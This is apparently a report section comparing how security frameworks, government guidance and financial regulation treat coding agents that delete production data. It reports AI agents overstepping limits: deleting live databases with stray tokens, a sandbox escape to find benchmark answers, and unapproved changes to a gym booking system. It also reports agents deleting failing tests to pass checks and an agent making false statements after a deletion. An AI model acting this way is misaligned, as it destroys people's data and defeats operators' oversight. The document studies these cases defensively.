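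OWASP lists three main causes: more functions than the agent needs, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act unchecked. The PocketOS deletion involved at least the last two, since the token's permissions were far too broad and the agent could use it without approval.

OWASP recommends giving an agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. This advice suits an application whose developer chooses each tool. It is harder to apply to a coding agent because its most important tool is usually the command line, which can do whatever the developer's account can do. The 2025 entry also describes agency that a developer has granted, whereas the PocketOS agent found the token it used in an unrelated file.

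### How votes and incidents set the ranking

Excessive Agency was sixth in OWASP's 2025 ranking. Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners, but in 2026 OWASP also used records of real incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders said they chose this weighting so that one noisy year of data could not override the judgement of hundreds of people.

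The vote and the incident data disagreed sharply on two risks. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation for the prompt injection gap, a "defense effect" in which companies defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because OWASP could use either a low or a high incident count to argue that the risk is serious.

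In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, called Excessive Agency the risk on which experts and the record "agree most clearly". Invicti agrees, though it also describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry where experts and the record fully match. Invicti also wrongly calls Excessive Agency's rise the biggest on the list. It rose three places, while unbounded consumption, in which an application uses far more computing resources than intended, rose four.

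The new ranking is good evidence that practitioners worry more about what agents can do, but much weaker evidence about accidents. Vulnerability databases record product flaws that an attacker could exploit. When a customer's own agent deletes a database using valid access, as happened at DataTalks.Club, there may be no such flaw to record, so the data probably undercounts accidents. OWASP also ranks accidents and attacks together, so the ranking does not show how much each contributed.

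Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he was sceptical of the ranking. He argues that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it can make it less secure. He also expects companies to respond with more gates and approval steps, which he thinks cannot work because an agent behaves differently each time it runs. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. This works for failures that someone can repair, but an agent that wipes the booking company's appointments cannot restore them by learning from the mistake.

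Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity software company, gave ReversingLabs a better answer to unpredictable behaviour, which is to keep a model's permissions fixed even though it may act differently each time. OWASP advises building the surrounding system so that when a model is fooled, "nothing important breaks". This advice works equally well when a model misunderstands its user, although "fooled" suggests an attacker.

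### Where the Agentic Top 10 places a deletion

OWASP has a separate list for models that act with tools and memory of their own. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced it in December 2025 and cited the Replit deletion as their example of a "rogue agent". An agent's deletion of production data could fall under at least four of the ten entries. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides, gives an example for each:

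| Entry | What goes wrong | Example | Attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses valid tools in a harmful way | A crafted request makes an agent treat valid records as "old" and delete them | Yes |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent inherits more authority than it should have | A powerful token leaks to another agent, and an attacker uses that agent to delete a code repository or make it public | Yes |
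| Unexpected Code Execution | An agent generates or runs unsafe code during a task | A web page persuades an agent to download and run a script | Yes |
| Rogue Agents | An agent becomes misaligned or compromised and acts independently | Replit's agent deletes a production database | No |

Tool misuse is the category that best fits an accidental deletion. The agent at PocketOS issued a valid command through a working interface, and the harm came from what the command did. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* lists ambiguous prompts as well as prompt injection among the causes of this risk. Sotiropoulos's example of deleting "old" records closely resembles the branch-deletion task in the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, where agents given vague requests often chose the wrong target even with no attacker involved.

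Privilege abuse describes another part of the PocketOS case. Sotiropoulos explains that agents often reuse credentials they find in their context, memory or tool output, even when nobody meant to pass them on. A company worried about either theft or mistakes could use that explanation to look for stray tokens.

"Rogue Agents" is a poor category for the Replit case. Sotiropoulos compares a rogue agent to an insider threat and attributes its behaviour to repeated injections, gradual drift or compromised components. Replit's agent could delete the data without any of these because it already had direct access to live records. The slide also describes the database as Replit's own, but it belonged to an app a Replit customer was building.

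The choice of category seems to be based on the agent's false statements after the deletion. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors associate rogue agents with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and OWASP's earlier incident table, *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, lists the Replit case under "deceptive behaviour". But the false statements came after the loss and did not cause it. On another slide, Sotiropoulos warns against seeing "deceptive" behaviour as something from a *Terminator* film and connects it with hallucination. A reader who takes the category literally might spend money on detecting deceptive agents before separating development and production databases.

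The same table lists another accident from July 2025, in which Google's command-line agent misunderstood a request and wiped a user's directory. OWASP classified it as unexpected code execution, so two accidental deletions from the same month are in different categories, neither of which is about accidental deletion. OWASP put an attack, in which a destructive prompt was planted in Amazon Q's code editor extension, under tool misuse and supply chain.

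One other entry in the Agentic Top 10, Cascading Failures, allows for accidents more openly. It covers "a single fault or malicious event" that spreads between agents. In Sotiropoulos's example, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, other agents trust its alert, and together they shut down systems that nobody was attacking. The booking company runs one agent at a time, so this entry would not cover most of its risk.

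Sotiropoulos recommends strict limits on tools, sandboxing, approval for each action, tokens tied to one workflow, and rate limits to reduce the blast radius. All of these could help with accidents, but his list of key mitigations does not include backups, even though the outcomes of the SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions depended on recoverable copies.

### Keeping coding agents away from production credentials

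OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* is much more specific. It names coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and notes that many developers let them act without confirmation and with the developer's full permissions. OWASP tells developers not to let agents reach production credentials, deployment keys or organisation-wide secrets from the development environment.

The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the database if the company had followed this rule. The guide also addresses most of the ways agents get production access unintentionally. For inherited access, OWASP recommends short-lived credentials for the current task and a sandbox that blocks credential stores and the settings of cloud command-line tools. For the deployment pipeline, it requires a person to review any change an agent makes to pipeline or deployment files. Agents that run inside the pipeline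 should get only the production secrets their job needs.

OWASP's advice on stray credentials is weaker. It says developers should never keep secrets in project files, where AI tools can read them, and should use environment variables, a vault or another encrypted store instead. But an agent's commands can normally read environment variables too. If the booking company moved the contractor's old token from a script into an environment variable, the agent could still use it. A vault is safer if the agent cannot log in to it.

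Most of the threat model in this OWASP guide concerns attackers who plant instructions in bug reports, documentation or connected tools. The accidents it describes mainly affect code. OWASP warns that agents routinely edit files outside the task, which reviewers miss because they are looking at the change they asked for, and that agents delete failing tests to make the checks pass. Someone can still catch either problem before release.

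For actions that take effect immediately, the guide again focuses on attackers. OWASP recommends sandboxing because a *compromised* agent would otherwise have the developer's privileges, and it advises against automatic approval on "untrusted or unfamiliar codebases". Familiar code is less likely to contain hidden instructions, but a destructive command is no safer there. A developer could still reasonably take OWASP's advice to mean that automatic approval is fine on a familiar project. Alexey Grigorev's infrastructure files were his own, and his agent still began creating unwanted resources in a mode that skipped approval prompts.

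The guide's section on sandboxing contains no advice on backups or database deletion. It also doesn't explain how a company can safely give an agent production access, for example to investigate slow queries. OWASP's rule that every AI-generated code change needs a human owner doesn't solve this problem, because a command run directly on a live system may not involve a code change.

### The argument that safety and security merge

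OWASP comes closest to naming the risk in its 2026 report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP argues that AI safety and AI security can no longer belong to separate teams once a system acts autonomously on production data. Safety here means preventing harm that a system causes on its own, and security means preventing harm by attackers.

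OWASP again uses the Replit case, but diagnoses it differently. No attacker was involved, but one could have used prompt injection to exploit the same permissions that let the agent delete the database. Limiting those permissions would therefore address both problems. Cyber Security News describes the argument similarly, calling one over-permissive design choice both "a safety flaw and a security gap". It reports that OWASP wants governance, monitoring and incident response to cover both kinds of failure together.

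This explanation is better than the "rogue agent" label because it points to something a company can change. It also makes one team responsible for checking what a coding agent can delete.

But the argument is strongest for permissions and recovery, which help with both kinds of harm. Other controls may help with only one. For example, a clarifying question would help with a vague request but may not stop an attacker who gives the agent clear instructions.

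A rule that Meta published shows what can go wrong when a company relies on security rules alone. According to Help Net Security, the rule allows an agent working without human approval to do no more than two of three things: read private data, take in material from untrusted sources, and send information outside the company. This is meant to stop an attacker from using the agent to steal data. But if the booking company's agent reads only the company's own files and has full rights over the live database, it could comply with the rule and still delete every appointment by mistake. A merged team would also need to ask what the agent can destroy.

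The report also shows why OWASP has begun to concentrate on coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 agentic projects it tracks. Claude Code had 22 published security advisories, second only to the workflow platform n8n, which had 57. These advisories describe vulnerabilities rather than accidental deletions, so they justify attention to the security of coding agents but don't measure how often those agents damage production. A high count may also partly reflect a company's willingness to disclose vulnerabilities.

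### What the Agent Control Standard specifies

In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard (ACS) as a donation. The standard covers how to enforce rules on an agent while it runs. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks (checks that run at set moments, as in Claude Code) and how companies can use them to apply the same policies across products.

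CIO Influence reports that these hooks fire when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, executes code or starts another agent. A policy then allows, denies or modifies the action before it reaches production systems. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* adds two more outcomes, asking about the action or deferring it.

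A separate component called a Guardian Agent makes the decision. Pillar Security, a contributor to the standard, writes that the hook sends along the tool, its arguments, the identity involved and earlier turns in the conversation. If the booking company's agent tried to delete the live appointments table, the Guardian could block the command under a policy against deleting production data, whether the agent was following a hidden instruction or had misread a legitimate one.

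A standard would let a company using several agents write a policy once instead of rewriting it for each. Bargury, who co-created ACS, contrasts this approach with "soft guardrails or wishful system prompts". Zenity and Pillar Security both sell agent security and would benefit from a common interface, but the distinction between an instruction and an enforced control is sound.

ACS standardises where a check happens, but each company still has to decide what to refuse. The booking company would have to write the rule about its appointments table, make sure the Guardian could recognise the live database, and use agent software that supports the hooks. Like a deny rule in Claude Code, a hook may miss a delete command inside a script. If a model makes the Guardian's decisions, those can also be wrong. A database credential without delete rights would still protect the table if the hook failed.

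### Attack catalogues and threat modelling

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which organises attacks into tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve) and techniques (how the attacker does it). In the July version of *ATLAS* (2026), each of the 16 tactic descriptions begins with "The adversary is". The entry on moving through a victim's systems notes that AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, but presents this as a reason for attackers to target them.

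The title of MITRE's technique *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* could almost describe the PocketOS case, but the definition requires an adversary who uses an agent's tool to destroy data and interrupt access to systems. An accident could involve the same command and the same damage and still fall outside it. Zenity's account of its contributions to ATLAS describes a technique in which attackers use an agent's tools to collect credentials, and this also excludes accidents.

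This scope is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, and a security team can still use the catalogue. MITRE also lists mitigations that would help with accidents, including restricting the permissions of an agent's tools and requiring human approval of its actions. The team could run an exercise based on MITRE's data destruction technique, then repeat it with an agent that deletes data by mistake in place of the attacker. Limits on deletion should work in both versions, but an alarm designed to detect intruders might work only in the first.

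The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, instead offers a method for threat modelling (working out in advance how a system could fail or be attacked) called MAESTRO. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider set of agents and users around it, and a team looks for threats within and between layers. The booking company could use MAESTRO to examine an accidental deletion, but it would need to ask specifically about mistakes, because a team that thinks only of attackers could work through all seven layers without considering accidents.

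### Results of the four tests

The tests below check whether each framework includes direct damage to production by a coding agent as a risk, even when no attacker is involved. MAESTRO is not in the table because it is a method whose results depend on the team using it.

| Framework | Named? | Own entry? | Specific controls? | Duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | Partly, within Excessive Agency | No | Partly: fewer tools and narrower permissions | No |
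| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Partly, through the Replit example | No, spread over at least four entries | Partly: tool limits, sandboxing, approval | No |
| Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet | Partly, with the focus on attacks | No | Yes, on production credentials | No |
| State of Agentic AI Security and Governance | Yes, as a failure without an attacker | No, part of a wider argument | Partly: joint control of safety and security | No |
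| Agent Control Standard | No | No | Partly: a way to enforce a company's own rules | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | No, attacks only | No | Partly: tool permissions and human approval | No |

OWASP's list of ten broad risks can't have an entry for every product and every kind of damage, so the lack of a separate entry for this risk matters less. Excessive Agency already gives a security team good grounds to restrict a coding agent. But a company that wanted to count its accidental deletions would have to create its own category, because OWASP's examples put similar events in different places.

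All six are voluntary. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, the 2026 LLM list includes a mapping to nine external frameworks. This makes OWASP's guidance easier to add to programmes that companies already run, but it can also lead a company to interpret a risk too narrowly. The definition of Excessive Agency includes mistakes, while ATLAS describes attackers. A company that follows the links from Excessive Agency to ATLAS could therefore mark the risk as covered without having planned for an accident.

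## What do government cyber security agencies advise?

Six government agencies advise organisations to require a person's approval before an AI agent deletes critical records. That would cover a coding agent with access to a live database, although the agencies do not discuss coding agents. A US military working group tells software teams more specifically that a person must authorise production changes. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to adapt its security controls for coding assistants but has not yet published a draft.

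### Five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. One of the two contributing US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), announced the guidance on 1 May.

The agencies consider harm from an agent's own behaviour as well as harm from attackers, so accidents are within scope. They sort the risks into five groups and give a scenario for each:

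| Group | What can go wrong | Scenario | Attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires | An attacker compromises a tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments | Yes |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because it checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker uses a customer support agent's old permissions to reach account and billing functions | Yes |
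| Behaviour | An agent acts in an unexpected or harmful way | An insider asks a patching agent to "clean up" the firewall logs too, and it deletes them | Yes |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents overload their own system, accept each other's false outputs and pick a malicious or misconfigured tool | Possibly |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents approve payments or update records together, and nobody can tell which one made an error | No |

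None of the scenarios involves a coding agent or a lost database. The closest is the patching agent, which uses its broad write access to delete valuable logs. The agencies explain that the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The same would be true if a hurried administrator had written the same prompt in good faith.

The agencies' discussion of behaviour risks deals with accidents more directly. An agent may misread an ambiguous request, or take a harmful shortcut to its goal, such as disabling security updates to avoid restarting a system. It may also combine tools in an unexpected order and turn a small error into a major failure. Something like this happened at DataTalks.Club, where a missing state file led, several steps later, to a command that destroyed the whole platform. Under privilege risks, they add that a misconfiguration or an inherited role can let an agent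 delete critical records.

### Controls that would protect a live database

The clearest advice on deletion is to require human approval. ASD and its partners warn that an agent's mistake could cause significant damage, "such as deletion of important data". They recommend approval wherever an error could do serious harm, such as for system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should also classify each action by its likely impact and whether it can be reversed. At the booking company, the agent might read the appointments table freely but need approval to delete it.

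Sorting actions this way should also keep approval requests rare, but the agencies do not warn that people may approve them by reflex.

The agencies recommend two credential controls that do not depend on anyone's attention: replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete, and issuing credentials for privileged actions only when they are needed. They list the first among the steps to take before deploying agents, so it should cover forgotten tokens as well as tokens given to an agent. Under this advice, PocketOS's domain token would have expired long before the agent found it.

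The agencies also recommend isolating agents from one another to limit the damage a failure can cause, and expanding their access and autonomy in phases. If an agent fails, the organisation should reduce its access again. This phased approach relies on good behaviour at one stage predicting good behaviour at the next, which may not be true after a change of model, as Anthropic found with its incident-response agent. The agencies partly anticipate this by recommending tests under different models, tools and levels of access.

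The agencies advise that, by default, an agent should stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. This would help with vague requests, but only if the agent detects the uncertainty.

The guidance is weakest on recovery. The agencies recommend "rollback mechanisms", which return an agent to an earlier, reliable pattern of behaviour but do not restore the data it has deleted. Elsewhere they ask for actions to be reversible, but they do not explain how to achieve this or mention backups. The booking company could follow the advice on rollback exactly and still lose its appointments.

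### Low-risk tasks and high-risk access

Early in the guidance, ASD and its partners write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Later they recommend special credentials for privileged actions, and approval by several agents and a person for high-stakes actions. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would have little need for these controls.

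The agencies recommend mechanisms that stop an agent from moving into riskier activities by itself, but they also explain how to permit privileged actions. Assuming that the controls are only meant to keep agents on low-risk work therefore doesn't resolve the apparent conflict in their advice.

It makes more sense to read the restriction as a starting point, because the agencies conclude by advising organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and prioritise reversibility over efficiency until security practices mature. In a notice of 24 July, ASD (2026) explicitly told organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". Neither document specifies what evidence would justify giving an agent riskier work, so a company with a coding agent has to decide for itself when production access is acceptable.

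The July notice followed a test in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a benchmark OpenAI had asked them to complete. OpenAI had deliberately left out some of its usual safeguards, so the test does not show how its products normally behave. ASD's response was still relevant to ordinary use. It recommended requiring approval for higher-risk activities and being able to reverse an agent's actions where necessary.

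A second Australian notice, in August 2026, concerned an AI assistant used to book gym classes. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant changed the gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian agency linked the case to the goal misalignment and unintended behaviour described in the Five Eyes guidance, and advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk tasks.

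Booking a gym class is a low-risk task, and the PocketOS agent was doing routine work in staging when it deleted the live database. In both cases, the danger came from what the agent could reach, and the task gave little indication of it. The agencies' separate advice never to give an agent broad access to critical systems is therefore a better guide for coding agents. For example, a developer at the booking company might ask an agent to change a font on the website, but if the developer's laptop is logged in to production, the agent has high-risk access.

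The gym case differs from the earlier database deletions because the agent belonged to a customer, so an outside program had interfered with the gym's live system. ASD advised online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. A company's own coding agent may not need a vulnerability to interfere with its live system, because it can use a valid credential.

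### Whether agents need a separate framework

ASD and its partners want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. Organisations can therefore apply established practices such as access management, monitoring and incident response.

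This resembles Amazon's argument that the Kiro incident was an access control problem. It is a good argument for controls such as narrow permissions, but the agencies also concede that governance designed for people "does not always translate effectively" to agents.

ASD also recommends using OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS to work out what could go wrong, although ATLAS leaves out accidents.

The guidance contains a better tool for accidents, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how people, software and equipment can interact to cause harm even when no single part has failed. The agencies recommend using it for safety and security together. It suits the DataTalks.Club case, where Terraform worked as designed and the agent's command was valid, but running it with the newly restored state file was disastrous. At the booking company, a team might list every instruction that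 an agent can send to the database, then ask when each would be harmful. An instruction to delete "the old table", for example, would be harmful if the agent and the developer meant different tables.

In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defined an "SI control incident" as significant actions by an agent that compromise its operator's policies or controls and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies must now write instead of "AI".

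The PocketOS deletion would probably meet this definition, since nobody told the agent to use the token or delete the volume, but the DataTalks.Club deletion probably would not, because Alexey Grigorev let the command run. A company that used this definition to count accidents would therefore miss those that a person had approved by mistake.

The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. The only recovery practice is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work.

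### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST's *SP 800-53* is a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems that many private companies also use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. *Managing Cybersecurity Risks in AI Use and Development* (2025), a summary by the US pension fund association NCTR, lists "coding assistant" as an example of a single agent. The tasks it lists for the assistant include editing files in a code repository, running tests and helping to deploy software.

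NIST therefore names coding agents as a use case but has not yet published controls for them. It aimed to publish its first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still describes both agent overlays as proposed. The most advanced document it lists is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data. A finished overlay would be optional, since NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of its suggestions as they need.

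NIST shares the Five Eyes view that existing methods can address much of the risk. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* describes managing AI risk with "methods similar to those required for any type of software". The booking company could use familiar access controls and add a rule for an agent that inherits a developer's login.

A separate project covers how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed software development and deployment as one of three possible use cases. They also asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. This is difficult for coding agents because an agent investigating slow queries may not need to change an index until it finds the cause.

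The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project, run by NIST's NCCoE, is still collecting comments. Its web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives "deploy code to production" as an example of what agents can do.

The project has also produced the closest official description of what happened at PocketOS. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that agents with broad access may cause "unintended damage, such as deleting entire datasets or codebases". It adds that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain more access.

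NIST also discusses agents that run on a developer's computer under the developer's own account. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and narrow, short-lived permissions, and suggests sandboxing those that run locally. It warns that relying too heavily on approval prompts causes "consent fatigue", its name for approval fatigue. NIST's blog post fills a gap in the Five Eyes guidance, but it has much less authority than a published standard. NIST followed the post in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

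In November, NIST (2026) published a full draft of a report that classifies attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. The law firm Pillsbury sees NIST's wider AI Agent Standards Initiative and related work as a sign of growing federal interest in agents' identity, security and compatibility with each other.

### US defence guidance on production changes

Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* gives software teams at the US Department of War a scale for deciding what an agent may do on each task. At level 0, the agent only gives advice. At level 3, it may run commands in a constrained environment such as a sandbox. At level 4, it may open a request to merge a code change, but a person decides whether to accept it. At level 5, it may merge or deploy by itself, which the guidance does not recommend for most environments.

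For production deployment, the working group recommends "4 at most; prefer human-driven". If a team's pipeline releases every merged change, a person would still have to accept the agent's change before it went live, which meets the requirement for a check outside the agent's control.

The scale has no level for an agent that sends commands directly to a live database. A careful team would infer that the agent may not do so, because level 3 confines commands to a constrained environment and even level 5 covers only merging and deployment. But choosing a level does not remove credentials from the developer's laptop, so an agent assigned to level 2 could still delete the database if it had access to a credential that allowed it.

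Code.mil warns that tools connected to repositories, pipelines or operational systems inherit significant privileges. It tells teams to limit, review and audit an agent's access as they would for an automated account.

The working group is less convincing when it calls "persona files" the main way to turn decisions about autonomy into "enforceable agent behavior". These files, such as CLAUDE.md, are written instructions, not enforced controls. Writing "you must not" instead of "try to avoid", as the group advises, may improve compliance but does not enforce it. The group also recommends automated pipeline scanning and using a second agent to check the first one's outputs. Both can catch faults in code before release, but neither would necessarily detect a direct command to a live database.

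The group also warns that human approval becomes "compliance theater" if an agent produces more work than people can properly examine. It advises teams to track how much AI output they review and how often they reject changes. At the booking company, a sudden rise in output with no extra review time would be a reason to slow down.

The working group is still revising the scale. A companion guide on code generation from Code.mil leaves fully autonomous agents for later.

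### How the guidance meets the four tests

| Guidance | Named? | Own entry? | Specific controls? | Duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance (ASD) | Partly: harmful deletion by agents in general | No, spread over several groups | Partly: approval for deletions, short-lived credentials | No |
| August notice (GovTech Review) | Partly: an assistant's unapproved changes to a live system | No | Partly: human review of agent actions | No |
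| Incident practices (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Partly: any significant undirected action | No | Partly: monitoring, shutdown and containment | No |
| Agent overlays (NIST) | Partly: coding assistants are a proposed example | Not yet | Not yet | No |
| *Back to the Future* (NIST) | Mostly: unintended deletion and stray credentials, for agents in general | No | Partly: separate identities, narrow permissions, sandboxes | No |
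| Defence guidance (Code.mil) | Partly: production deployment by coding agents | Partly: a line in a table of tasks | Yes: a person authorises production changes | Partly |

The defence guidance partly meets the duty criterion because the department requires AI tools to be authorised before its teams use them. The autonomy levels are recommendations, and the guidance does not bind ordinary companies such as the booking firm. Banks have binding rules on operational risk, but regulators wrote most of them before coding agents existed.

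## Do operational risk rules in finance, audit and insurance cover it?

If a coding agent deletes live data at a bank in the European Union, the bank must by law record the incident, restore the data and fix the cause, and it may have to report the incident. These duties apply to technology failures in general, and the articles that impose them do not mention AI. Some financial supervisors have begun to mention AI agents, but they mostly discuss agents that serve customers or move money. Insurance cover is less certain, because a policy written with hackers in mind may not pay when a firm's own agent does the damage.

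### What the EU act requires before anything goes wrong

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) binds banks, insurers, payment firms and most other kinds of financial company. It would not bind the booking company. Four of its requirements bear directly on production access:

- **Access.** A firm must limit access to what is "required for legitimate and approved functions and activities only".
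- **Changes.** All changes to its systems must be "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner".
- **Data.** Its technology must prevent the loss of data and protect data from poor administration and human error, among other risks.
- **Backups.** It must back up its data and test the backups periodically. When it restores data using its own systems, these must be physically and logically separate from the original.

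These requirements apply whether a person or a program causes the harm. A login that can delete live payments gives an agent far more access than it needs to fix a web page. A bank that lets agents inherit such logins would therefore find it hard to show that it meets the first requirement.

Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request it and carry it out. The developer who gives a coding agent a task usually also answers its approval prompts, so that developer's click would not be an independent approval. The Amazon engineers in the Kiro case skipped a similar check.

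The rule on changes may not cover changes to data, because it lists only software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters. Deleting a whole table alters the database's structure, so it probably counts as a change to a system, but deleting every row in the table might not. The requirements on access and data loss would still apply.

Firms must also continuously identify all sources of technology risk. A bank that gave coding agents to hundreds of developers would struggle to argue that it didn't have to consider what those agents might delete.

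### A bank's agent deletes a payments table

Suppose a developer at a German bank asks an agent to remove some old test payments. The agent runs under the developer's login, mistakes the live database for a test copy and deletes the table of payments waiting to go out. Payments stop for five hours. DORA's duties would apply in roughly this order:

1. **Record.** An incident is an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. It needs no attacker, since DORA separately defines a cyber-attack as a "malicious" incident. The bank must record every incident, including minor ones.
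2. **Classify.** The bank assesses the clients and transactions affected, the duration, the geographical spread, the data lost, the importance of the service and the cost. An incident is major if it has a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions. Five hours without outgoing payments could well qualify, though the exact thresholds are in a separate regulation.
3. **Report.** If the incident is major, the bank sends its national authority an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. If it affects clients' financial interests, the bank must also tell them without undue delay.
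4. **Restore.** The bank recovers the table and checks it against other records, which should reveal any payment that is missing or duplicated.
5. **Remedy.** The bank must identify, document and address the root causes. After a major incident it must also tell its management body which new controls it will introduce. That body has ultimate responsibility for the bank's technology risk.

This definition of an incident is wider than the US agencies' "SI control incident", which would probably exclude a deletion a person had approved. Even if the German developer had approved the command without understanding it, the loss of live payments would still have been unplanned.

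If the bank restored the table in ten minutes, the incident might not be major, in which case the bank would not have to report it. It would still have to record the incident and deal with the cause. Repeated small incidents can together count as a major one, which the bank must report.

### Would the report show that an agent acted?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) contains the reporting form. None of its options for the type of incident or the root cause names AI. For the root cause, the bank chooses one or more of five categories (malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external event) and then selects more detailed options. Several could fit the deleted table:

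| What the bank thinks went wrong | Closest option on the form |
|---|---|
| The agent inherited a login with too much access | Process failure, with "identity and access management" as the detail |
| The deletion bypassed the approval process | Process failure, with "change management" as the detail |
| The developer approved the command by mistake | Human error: mistake |
| The agent misread the request | System failure: other, with an explanation |
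| The agent's maker supplied a faulty product | External event: third-party failures |

"Data destruction" is on the form too, but only as a technique that an attacker uses.

The final report must also include a written account covering "all underlying reasons and primary factors". A full account would mention the agent, but a bank that considered the agent's involvement a coincidence, as Amazon did with the Kiro outage, might describe only the overly broad permissions. Even if every bank mentioned its agent, a supervisor would have to search the written accounts to count such cases, because the tick-box answers would not separate them from other failures.

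### The Basel Committee on accidents

In March 2021 the Basel Committee issued two sets of principles, one on operational resilience and one on managing operational risk, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Basel Committee Issues Principles for Operational Resilience, Risk* (2021). The principles address change management and technology in general terms, so they cover an agent's mistakes by implication. The Committee's standards take legal effect only when countries adopt them.

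The Basel Committee (2026) published a report in June on how banks handle technology incidents with no malicious cause. An accidental deletion fits this category. According to iason, a consultancy, the report covers 16 jurisdictions and identifies four main causes: poor change control, weak design and testing, capacity problems, and failures at outside providers. Poor change control was the most frequently reported cause. Coding agents that bypass the change process could make this problem worse.

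The published summaries present AI more as a remedy than as a cause of accidents. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on ICT risk management range of practices* (2026) says industry panellists recommended automation, including AI, with appropriate human oversight. In its announcement, the Basel Committee mentioned AI models in connection with banks' cyber security. It offered the report's practices as reference points that banks and supervisors may adapt, not as requirements.

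### What financial supervisors say about agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone furthest. Its guidelines on AI risk, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle by October 2028. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

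Firms remain accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. A bank therefore could not simply blame the agent's maker, though it might argue that an internal coding tool is not part of a delivered service.

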